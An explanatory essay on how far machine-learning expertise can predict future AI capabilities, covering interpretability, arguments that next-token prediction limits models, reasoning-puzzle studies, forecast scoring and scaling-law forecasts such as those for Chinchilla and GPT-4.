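# Machine-learning expertise as a guide to future AI capabilities

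## What do machine-learning researchers understand about their models?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which people build programs that improve at a task by adjusting to data, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its best-known products today are language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Governments, investors and journalists often ask machine-learning specialists what these systems will be able to do in five or ten years, and many specialists answer from what they know about how the models work. But the designers of a language model know almost everything about how they made it and rather little about the finished model. This makes them unlike an engineer who designed a bridge and can say what load it will carry.

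### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. The program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into lists of numbers, which pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and then a block of simple units called neurons, which transforms the result. The model then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The parameters determine these probabilities. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters, which start as random values.

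The first stage of training is next-token prediction. The training program feeds in a stretch of real text, reads off the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, and computes a penalty, the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.20 costs 1.61, and a probability of 0.21 would cost 1.56. The program then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would lower the average loss, and moves them all a small step that way. In symbols:

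θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers give the model tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, have it produce many attempts, and score the attempts with an automatic check or a second model. The update now makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable, so nobody has to supply a worked solution.

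Developers can extend what a model can do in use without changing its parameters. They can connect it to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, or give it more computing time to write out long working before it answers. The whole system can then do tasks at which the model alone fails. It is therefore safest to define a capability as a task that an AI system can do to a stated standard, regardless of how the system works internally.

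Nothing in these steps contains instructions for adding two numbers or for finding the error in a contract. The people who write the training program specify only a rule for changing parameters. Whatever procedure the finished network follows when it adds is a pattern in those parameters that arose because it lowered the loss or raised the reward. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability research tries to find a model's internal processes by examining its internal activity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares making these models to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where the grower sets the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure. The Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg makes a similar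 comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), saying that a person can water and weed a tomato plant without any idea of how it works.

A gardener can predict roughly when tomatoes will ripen without understanding the plant's cells. So when machine-learning researchers forecast AI capabilities, it matters what kind of knowledge they have.

### Five kinds of knowledge

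"Understanding a model" can mean knowing its design and training procedure, being able to make training work in practice, knowing the regularities measured in training, knowing what happens inside the trained model, or having a theory of why training works. In 2026, researchers have much more of some of these kinds of understanding than of others.

The people who build a model know its design and training procedure almost completely. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and that an experimenter can record every parameter and intermediate value. They see complexity, not opacity, as the obstacle to a theory. Outsiders may know much less. OpenAI, for example, lets anyone download its gpt-oss models, but as Barez and colleagues note, it has not fully disclosed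 the training that makes them unusually hard to modify. Knowledge of the design is enough to settle some forecasts, such as how much text a model can take in at once or how much computation an answer will take. Specialists also draw a much bolder inference from it, that next-token prediction permanently rules out certain capabilities.

Engineers also have a lot of practical skill, though it is hard to write down. They know, mostly from experience, which mixtures of data tend to help, how large a step to take in training, and what to do when a training run goes wrong. According to Simon and colleagues, trial and error produced most of today's training methods, and theory plays little part in daily practice. Because engineers can usually measure whether a change helped, trial and error has let the field improve its products quickly without understanding them. Their control over training is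 crude, however. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* describes training as mostly an "open loop", meaning that developers cannot steer it while it is going on. (Goodfire is an interpretability startup developing a way to do this, so it has an interest in making the criticism.) Practical skill should help most with forecasts about the next model or two, such as whether better data will fix a known weakness. It should help less with forecasts about untried methods, since engineers acquired their skill on the present ones.

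The best-known measured regularities are scaling laws, formulas that link a model's average prediction error to its size, its data or its computing power. Simon and colleagues compare them to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke. Kepler's laws are a good comparison for forecasting because they gave the positions of the planets decades before Newton explained the orbits. Similarly, anyone with the published numbers can extend a scaling curve without knowing what causes it. Developers rely on scaling laws when they decide how to allocate their computing power. But the laws describe an average, so a forecaster may know quite accurately how well a future model will predict text without knowing whether it will be able to prepare a tax return. Barez and colleagues report that researchers can predict the overall loss before training, but that abrupt transitions upset this kind of extrapolation for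 individual capabilities.

Researchers disagree most about mechanistic understanding, meaning knowledge of the processes inside a trained model that produce its behaviour. For years, single neurons seemed to make no sense. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. The usual remedy was to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed activity into cleaner "features". Researchers extracted millions of these from large models but found them less useful than they had hoped. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that different teams produced conflicting maps of the same model, and that a feature which seemed to mean "God" might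 activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to the idea.

Barez and colleagues surveyed research up to mid-2026 and found that current methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour. The more detailed methods also take a lot of computation. One of them can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with nine billion parameters, which makes it impractical for the largest models. Even careful explanations can turn out to be incomplete. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how toy networks, far simpler than any commercial model, perform group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete.

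In October 2026, Nick Cammarata offered a more hopeful view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field, himself included, had misread its classic evidence. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape common to both. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job.

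The next month, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) reported firmer tests on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in its specialised blocks, the loss rose by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested, then asked another model to use the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test, because a passage about the Titanic is easier to tell from random text than from other passages about ships. The small active share may also be misleading. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each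 token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so a larger model leaves more to explain at every step.

Other specialists were even less impressed. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called it interesting but no significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's internal processes. His figure is almost certainly not a measurement, because the field has no agreed unit for how much of a model it has explained. It is also compatible with Cammarata's figure, since most neurons may have a short description while nearly everything the network does with them in combination remains unexplained.

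Better mechanistic understanding could help researchers predict when a model will fail. Two models can give identical answers on a test even if one uses a general method and the other uses a shortcut that breaks on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers could tell in advance which one will fail only by examining how the models work internally. This understanding would help less directly with predictions about a model that nobody has trained yet, because there is no model to examine.

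Theory is the scarcest of the five. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about it, but they call the present understanding "primitive" and think the mysteries are arguably deeper than they were ten or twenty years ago. The promising pieces so far are simplified networks whose learning mathematicians can solve exactly, idealised limits such as infinitely wide layers, and rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones. A mature theory might let a researcher calculate how a given design and dataset would perform before spending the money on training. But the theory Simon and colleagues expect would mostly describe aggregate statistics of learning, which might be too coarse for many purposes, because a forecaster usually wants to know about a particular task.

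### What a forecast can be about

People who argue about the future of AI are often answering different questions. For example, the claim that AI will translate novels as well as a professional may mean that such a system is possible, that it will arrive by some date, or that it will put translators out of work.

Knowledge of a model's design seems to bear most directly on whether a capability is possible. However, successes are more informative than failures on this question. One good translation of a difficult novel would be strong evidence that AI can produce such translations, but after any number of failures, a larger model, or the same model with better tools, might still succeed.

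When a capability arrives depends on the model, but also on how much money companies spend, how many chips they can buy, whether they care about novels, and whether someone has a new idea. A specialist who correctly judges that a capability is possible can still predict its arrival decades too early or too late.

Machine-learning expertise helps even less in predicting the effects of a capability than in predicting the capability itself. If a system could translate books well, publishers might still not trust it, readers might prefer a human translator, prices might fall enough to expand the market, or a court might rule on copyright. An economist or a publisher may well know more about these things than the person who trained the model. When a machine-learning specialist predicts mass unemployment among translators, only part of the prediction rests on their expertise.

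### How to score a forecast

To compare forecasters one needs questions with clear answers and forecasts in the form of probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. For each question, write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract this from the stated probability, and square the result. The score is the average of the squares, so lower is better. Suppose that a forecaster answers three questions about what AI systems will do by the end of a year:

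| Event | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system passes a certain exam | 90% | happened (1) | 0.01 |
| A system wins a certain contest | 70% | did not happen (0) | 0.49 |
| A system runs a shop unaided for a month | 20% | did not happen (0) | 0.04 |

The average is 0.54 divided by 3, or 0.18. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who says 50% to everything would score 0.25. A colleague who leans the same way on all three but gives 100%, 100% and 0% also gets two right and one wrong. Because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, the colleague scores 0.33, worse than someone who always says 50%.

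A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance come true. Three questions are too few to show this, and even thirty show it only roughly. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of the events on a list happen, someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated. Their Brier score would be 0.21, and a forecaster who knows the subject should get a lower, better score.

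Researchers can use such scores to test whether people with more of any of the five kinds of knowledge predict future AI capabilities better than people with less. People have these kinds of knowledge in different mixtures. An insider, who works at a company that trains the most capable models, may know the design of a model that the public has not seen. An academic theorist may never have trained a large model, and an outsider, who does no machine-learning research, may know only the published trends.

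## Can the way a model is built show what it will never do?

People who predict that AI systems will never do some task often argue from how the systems work. Written out in full, the argument usually goes like this:

1. Today's AI systems are built or trained in a certain way, Y.
2. No system built or trained in that way can do task X.
3. Future AI systems will still be built or trained in that way.

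If all three premises are true, future AI systems will not do X. Some arguments of this form are good. An engineer who knows that a pocket calculator has an eight-digit display can say, without testing it, that it will never show a nine-digit number.

Machine-learning specialists can reliably describe how today's systems are built. They have a harder time saying what no system of that kind can do, because that claim covers every network the training could produce, including networks much larger than any that exist. Whether future systems will be of the same kind depends on what engineers try and what companies pay for. The description of a system can also change meaning partway through an argument. For example, "next-token predictor" may describe how developers trained a model or what happens inside it, and a limit that follows from one meaning may not follow from the other.

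### "It only predicts the next word"

The best-known argument from next-token prediction is a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

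As long as A only wants to chat, the octopus can reply well enough. Then A writes that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot give useful advice, because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to. It has learned the form of the language without its meaning, which they define as a link between words and something outside language. They think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

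This is mainly an argument about understanding. Someone could accept that a text-only model understands nothing and still leave open which tasks it can do. But in an appendix, Bender and Koller also argued that a specific task was beyond any pure language model. They gave GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" to complete, and it failed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), published the same year as Bender and Koller's paper, describes OpenAI's GPT-3, which also learned only from text. It reports that GPT-3, after seeing a few worked examples, correctly answered all the two-digit additions in the test.

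In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander explains what is wrong with such arguments by comparing training to evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, but a person doing algebra is not thinking about either. Similarly, the training objective explains why a network has its internal procedures but does not describe them. Alexander's example is a study by researchers at Anthropic of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. The researchers found that the model tracks the number of characters in the line as a position on a spiral curve in six dimensions and makes comparisons by rotating such curves, which nobody could have worked out from the training objective.

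Researchers have explained some small networks more completely. For *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on clock arithmetic, in which totals wrap round to 0 at 113. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and failed on all others. Much later in training it began to get unfamiliar sums right, and the researchers found that it was now turning numbers into angles and adding them as rotations around a circle. The training objective had not changed, so it alone cannot have determined which procedure the network used.

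An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), more closely resembles the octopus thought experiment. They trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found a record of the board's current state in its internal activity. When they altered this record, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Keeping track of the board was apparently the easiest way to predict the moves.

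These were small networks, each trained for one narrow job. They show that prediction can produce general procedures and something like a model of the world, but not that it will do so for any particular task. The octopus argument still holds for tasks that need information that is neither in the training data nor derivable from it, since no amount of training on that data will supply it. However, a real language model has read a great deal about bears and sticks, while the octopus has read only the messages of two islanders. Bender and Koller also limited their claim to systems that learn from form alone. Developers have since added images, tools and reinforcement learning, so the argument doesn't apply to many current systems.

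### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a more mathematical argument in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

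P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a 500-token answer, roughly a page of text, is entirely correct is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Yann LeCun concluded that language models that generate text one token at a time are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the model never corrects its errors. If the model later corrects 99% of them, the rate of lasting errors is 0.01%, and the probability of a correct page is 0.9999^500, or about 95%.

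| Length of answer in tokens | Correct, with no repair | Correct, if the model repairs 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% |
| 5,000 | almost 0% | 61% |
| 50,000 | almost 0% | 0.7% |

Repair at a fixed rate only delays the decay, allowing the answer to be a hundred times longer before the same decay sets in. Deciding whether long answers must fail therefore requires examining the formula's assumptions. Miranda (2026) lists three in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one.

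The assumption that models never recover is the weakest. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs Are Doomed* pointed out that a model can write down a wrong estimate while working through a problem, revise it, and end with the right answer. Mathematical versions of the argument still tend to assume that this doesn't happen. For example, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives its results for long outputs from assumptions that imply later tokens never undo an earlier error. LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to the blog post *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

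Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the idea that all tokens are equally risky. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context, and suggest that these "key" tokens carry most of the risk. Concentrating the risk does not help much by itself. If 45 of the 500 tokens carried all the risk, each would have an 11% chance of being wrong, and the page would be correct only 0.5% of the time. Accuracy falls more slowly in their model only because they assume that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, so that a book contains few more crucial choices than a chapter. This may be true of some texts, but they have not measured it, and they describe their model as a synthesis, not a derivation.

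The argument also depends on an ambiguity in e, which could count every visible slip or only those that ruin the answer for good. The rate of visible slips may well be 1%, but many of them do no lasting harm. The formula is much harder to dispute if e counts only the ruinous slips, but then there is no evidence that e is anywhere near 1%, or that it will stay the same as models improve.

One experiment shows how far engineers can reduce the error rate without a better model. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the task into single moves. For each move, they gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, the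 current position and a written strategy. Their program threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, and collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

The reason voting works so well is that errors become rarer very quickly as the required lead grows. If a single answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with this probability:

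P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Suppose that p is 99%. With a required lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves, which gives the whole run a 34% chance of being perfect. A lead of four reduces the error rate to about one in 96 million moves and raises that chance to 99%. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so a task ten times as long needs only a slightly larger lead.

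Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so they tested careful execution, not the ability to work out a solution. Voting also works only if errors differ from one attempt to the next. The errors in their trials mostly did, and in two runs over 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times. But if a model has learned a false fact, it will probably repeat it in every attempt, and the wrong answer will win the vote. Compounding errors are therefore a difficulty on long tasks, especially when nobody can divide the work into small steps or check them, though the formula gives no reason to think the difficulty is permanent.

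PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun repeated the verdict in September 2025. His other argument for a different design does not depend on the formula. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported, he argued that safe and meaningful action requires a "world model", a system that predicts the results of a given action and learns from video and other sensory data as well as text.

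### What a transformer can compute in one pass

LeCun's Harvard slides also contain a better argument, that a language model performs a constant number of steps between its input and its output. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. It can do a lot of work in parallel, but only a limited number of steps one after another. This is a problem for tasks where each step needs the result of the last, such as following a long chain of connections through a railway map.

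In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a class of circuits called TC⁰ can compute anything an idealised transformer can compute in one pass. *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines these circuits as consisting of AND, OR and NOT gates, and majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. The circuit may get wider as the input gets longer, but its depth, the number of gates a signal passes through in succession, must stay below a fixed bound.

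This limits what transformers can do in one pass. Showing that a particular problem is beyond this limit also requires proving that no TC⁰ circuit can solve it, which nobody has done for most interesting problems. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore rely on unproved assumptions. For example, they show that transformers cannot solve linear equations in one pass if L ≠ P, that is, if some problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time need more than a tiny (logarithmic) amount of memory. For the railway map, the corresponding assumption is that TC⁰ circuits cannot solve every problem a computer can solve with that little memory, so *Let Me Think!* describes the theorem only as evidence that a transformer cannot directly tell whether two points in a network are connected.

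Complexity theorists have long believed both assumptions but have not been able to prove either. The assumptions do not depend on the better-known conjectures that certain logic puzzles take exponential time, so they could be true even if those conjectures are false. If the assumptions are false, these particular limits no longer apply.

The limits apply to one pass, and a language model makes a new pass for every token it writes. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result on the next pass, so its own text serves as working memory. Merrill and Sabharwal analysed this written working, called "chain of thought", in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), proofs about chain of thought usually use the written tokens to record the state of a simple computer and the contents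 of its memory, while the model carries out the computer's steps one by one.

How much writing out steps helps depends on how many steps the model writes. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result, transformers can solve exactly those problems that are in P if the number of steps can grow as any polynomial of the input's length, such as its square or cube. With no limit on the number of steps, they can imitate any computer program. LeCun's "constant number of computational steps" is therefore true of each token but not of a whole answer.

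These theorems also do not show that language models will eventually solve everything. A proof that suitable parameters exist does not show that training will find them, and a polynomial number of steps can still be too expensive to run. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They do not give the input size at which a particular model will start to fail, and a model with more layers may handle any railway map a passenger is likely to need.

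### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued for a limit using experiments instead of theorems. They tested "reasoning models", which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long working before they answer. The main ones were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They gave the models four puzzles of adjustable difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi, and checked every move with a simulator.

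All the models got worse as the puzzles grew, and beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to about zero. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time but usually failed with eight disks. Just before their accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help, even though they then only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

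The quickest reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen found a clear mistake in another of the puzzles, River Crossing. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the Apple team had counted the models' answers to these impossible versions as failures.

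Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Most models failed well before that, which he attributed to their tendency to cut long lists short. When he instead asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

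In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. A model that was only shortening its answer would not have made an illegal move so early. The models also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

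In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues then repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test whether the length of the answers explained the earlier failures, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies working together did even worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. But in River Crossing, the model solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It had most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

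The Apple team had found a real weakness, which the output limit only partly explains, but their test exaggerated it. Their claims about fundamental barriers went beyond the evidence. Within months, Meyerson and colleagues got a smaller model to complete the puzzle with 20 disks by having it work one move at a time, with an explicit record of the position and a vote on every move.

The two sides also disagreed about what should count as success. The Apple team excluded tools because they wanted to study the models' own reasoning, and compared this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. That makes sense for their purpose, but a forecaster who wants to know what AI systems will be able to do has to allow tools, since anyone who needed to move 15 disks would let the model write a program.

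An observation by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple points to a more useful way of reasoning from design. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. They suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them in training.

### A prediction that worked

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the same fact as the octopus argument, that language models learn by predicting text. ("Autoregression" means predicting each item in a sequence from the ones before it.) They asked what this should make harder for models, rather than what it makes impossible. They predicted that models would do worse when the right answer is improbable text, even on tasks where probability ought not to matter.

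Decoding a simple cipher is such a task. In the cipher called rot-13, the writer replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along in the alphabet, so every coded message has exactly one right solution. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises this product:

P(input | output) × P(output)

Here P(input | output) measures how well a proposed solution fits the coded message, and P(output) measures how common such a text is. For a perfect decoder, every wrong solution has a fit of zero, so it does not matter how common the text is. But a neural network only approximates the fit. If the right solution fits the message 100 times better than a rival does, but the rival is 1,000 times more common as English text, the product of the two is ten times higher for the wrong solution.

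To test this, McCoy and colleagues prepared ordinary sentences from a news site, odd but grammatical versions of them, and versions with the words shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the solution was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was improbable. In one odd sentence, it changed the made-up name "Annathon" to the more familiar "Annabeth". It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not.

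"Embers of Autoregression" also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of the same difficulty. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of the correct 490.2.

The researchers chose tasks on which they expected the models to struggle, so these figures are weak evidence of how well GPT-4 did in general. They predicted that some tasks would be harder than others, and explicitly did not argue that language models cannot do the harder ones.

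This caution proved justified when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same researchers repeated some of the tests on a preview version. On the cipher, o1 did far better than GPT-4, but it still scored 92% for the most probable solutions and only 47% for the least probable. It would therefore have been wrong to say in 2023 that language models cannot decode improbable messages.

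The difference between common and rare tasks had shrunk much more. For example, o1 was almost perfect at making acronyms from the second letters of words, although people nearly always use the first. Some of the difference came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with the same letter, o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than reverse order. It also tended to write more working when the answer was improbable, even on some tasks it nearly always got right.

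DeepSeek-R1 shows a hint of the same tendency. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a single example in which the model decoded a message correctly, but only after repeatedly doubting the solution because it did not make sense in English. The model then failed to encode a message with the same kind of cipher. One example proves little, and a newer model could avoid the problem by running a few lines of code. McCoy and colleagues themselves suggested adding a component that runs code.

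### Which inferences from design are sound

McCoy and colleagues did better than the other sceptics partly because they assumed less. They assumed only that an imperfect predictor would lean towards probable text, whatever procedure training had produced, and that future systems would keep some of the same training. When developers added reinforcement learning, the predicted effect became weaker but did not disappear. Specialists can make many useful predictions of this kind, about which tasks will be harder, which errors will be common and where a system will need more time. These predictions can be wrong about the size of an effect, and they are little help in judging when a capability will arrive.

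Arguing from a limited resource is also sound, as long as the conclusion mentions the resource. A model cannot use information it has no access to, and it probably cannot trace arbitrarily long chains of connections in one pass. Engineers can use such limits to decide what to change. The one-pass limit is a reason to let the model write out its working, and the compounding-error formula is a reason to check each step. A specialist who identifies a real limit may therefore be showing engineers what to improve next, so it is especially risky to predict that a model will never overcome it.

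To show that AI will never do something, an argument would have to cover every change that developers might make, including more intermediate steps, outside tools, different training data and completely new designs. A few limits are that general. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. But nobody has shown that people can escape such limits, so they do not help to identify tasks that people can do and AI cannot.

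A transformer with unlimited written steps can imitate any program, but that doesn't mean companies will soon train one to run a hospital. A specialist who forecasts from a model's design, whether optimistically or pessimistically, should say which features of the design the forecast depends on and how long they are likely to last. For example, knowledge of transformers supports the forecast that models that answer without written working will still fail at long chains of connections in 2028, and anyone can check it. The forecast that AI will never reason depends mostly on guesses about what other people will invent.

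## How much of a model's behaviour can be predicted before it is trained?

McCoy and colleagues used the way OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict which tasks it would do worse on, but they could not predict how well it would do on any of them. Numerical forecasts usually come from measuring smaller models and extrapolating the trend.

### Scaling laws as forecasts

The simplest scaling law gives a model's loss, its average prediction error, as a function of the computing power that goes into training it:

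L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The constant c is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The rest, aC^b, is avoidable error. The exponent b is a negative number that sets how quickly this error shrinks as C grows, and a sets its size. Engineers train a series of small models, find the values of a, b and c that best fit the results, and then predict the large model's error by putting in the C they have budgeted for it.

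Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.2, b is −0.1 and c is 1, and that C is a fraction of what the planned model will use:

| Computing power | Avoidable error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 1/100 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| 1/10 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 (the planned model) | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Every tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining avoidable error. The curve is smooth, which makes it easy to extend, but each successive tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement.

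A more detailed formula led to one of the field's clearest successful forecasts. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind split the avoidable error into a part that shrinks with the number of parameters and a part that shrinks with the amount of training text. Their measurements implied that developers were making models too large and training them on too little text. They therefore trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, on more than four times as much text, using about the same computing power. As they had expected, Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test. In 2024, however, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues read the data points off one of the paper's charts and found that the published formula fitted them poorly.

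The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a bolder extrapolation. OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the formula to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

They also tried to forecast something closer to a capability, the share of attempts in which GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises. Here they used models with at most a thousandth of the computing power and a different formula:

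−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The left side is the average, over a group of problems, of minus the logarithm of the model's chance of solving each one. It falls towards zero as the model improves. The engineers estimated the positive constants α and k from the small models. They left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and registered their predictions before training ended. OpenAI charts the result for one group, where the forecast was very close, and reports that the forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

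The numbers in this forecast were fixed in advance, but it covered only problems that the small models could sometimes solve. If a small model fails a problem in every attempt, its pass rate is too low to measure, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Trends can also mislead. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking when a sensible bet lost or a foolish one won. Earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed this trend.

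OpenAI hoped in 2023 that registering forecasts before large training runs would become a common goal. Laboratories still express confidence in scaling laws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the essay *Three Observations* (2025) that these laws are accurate over many orders of magnitude. But he was describing a model's "intelligence", which has no agreed unit, so his claim is harder to check than the forecast for GPT-4.

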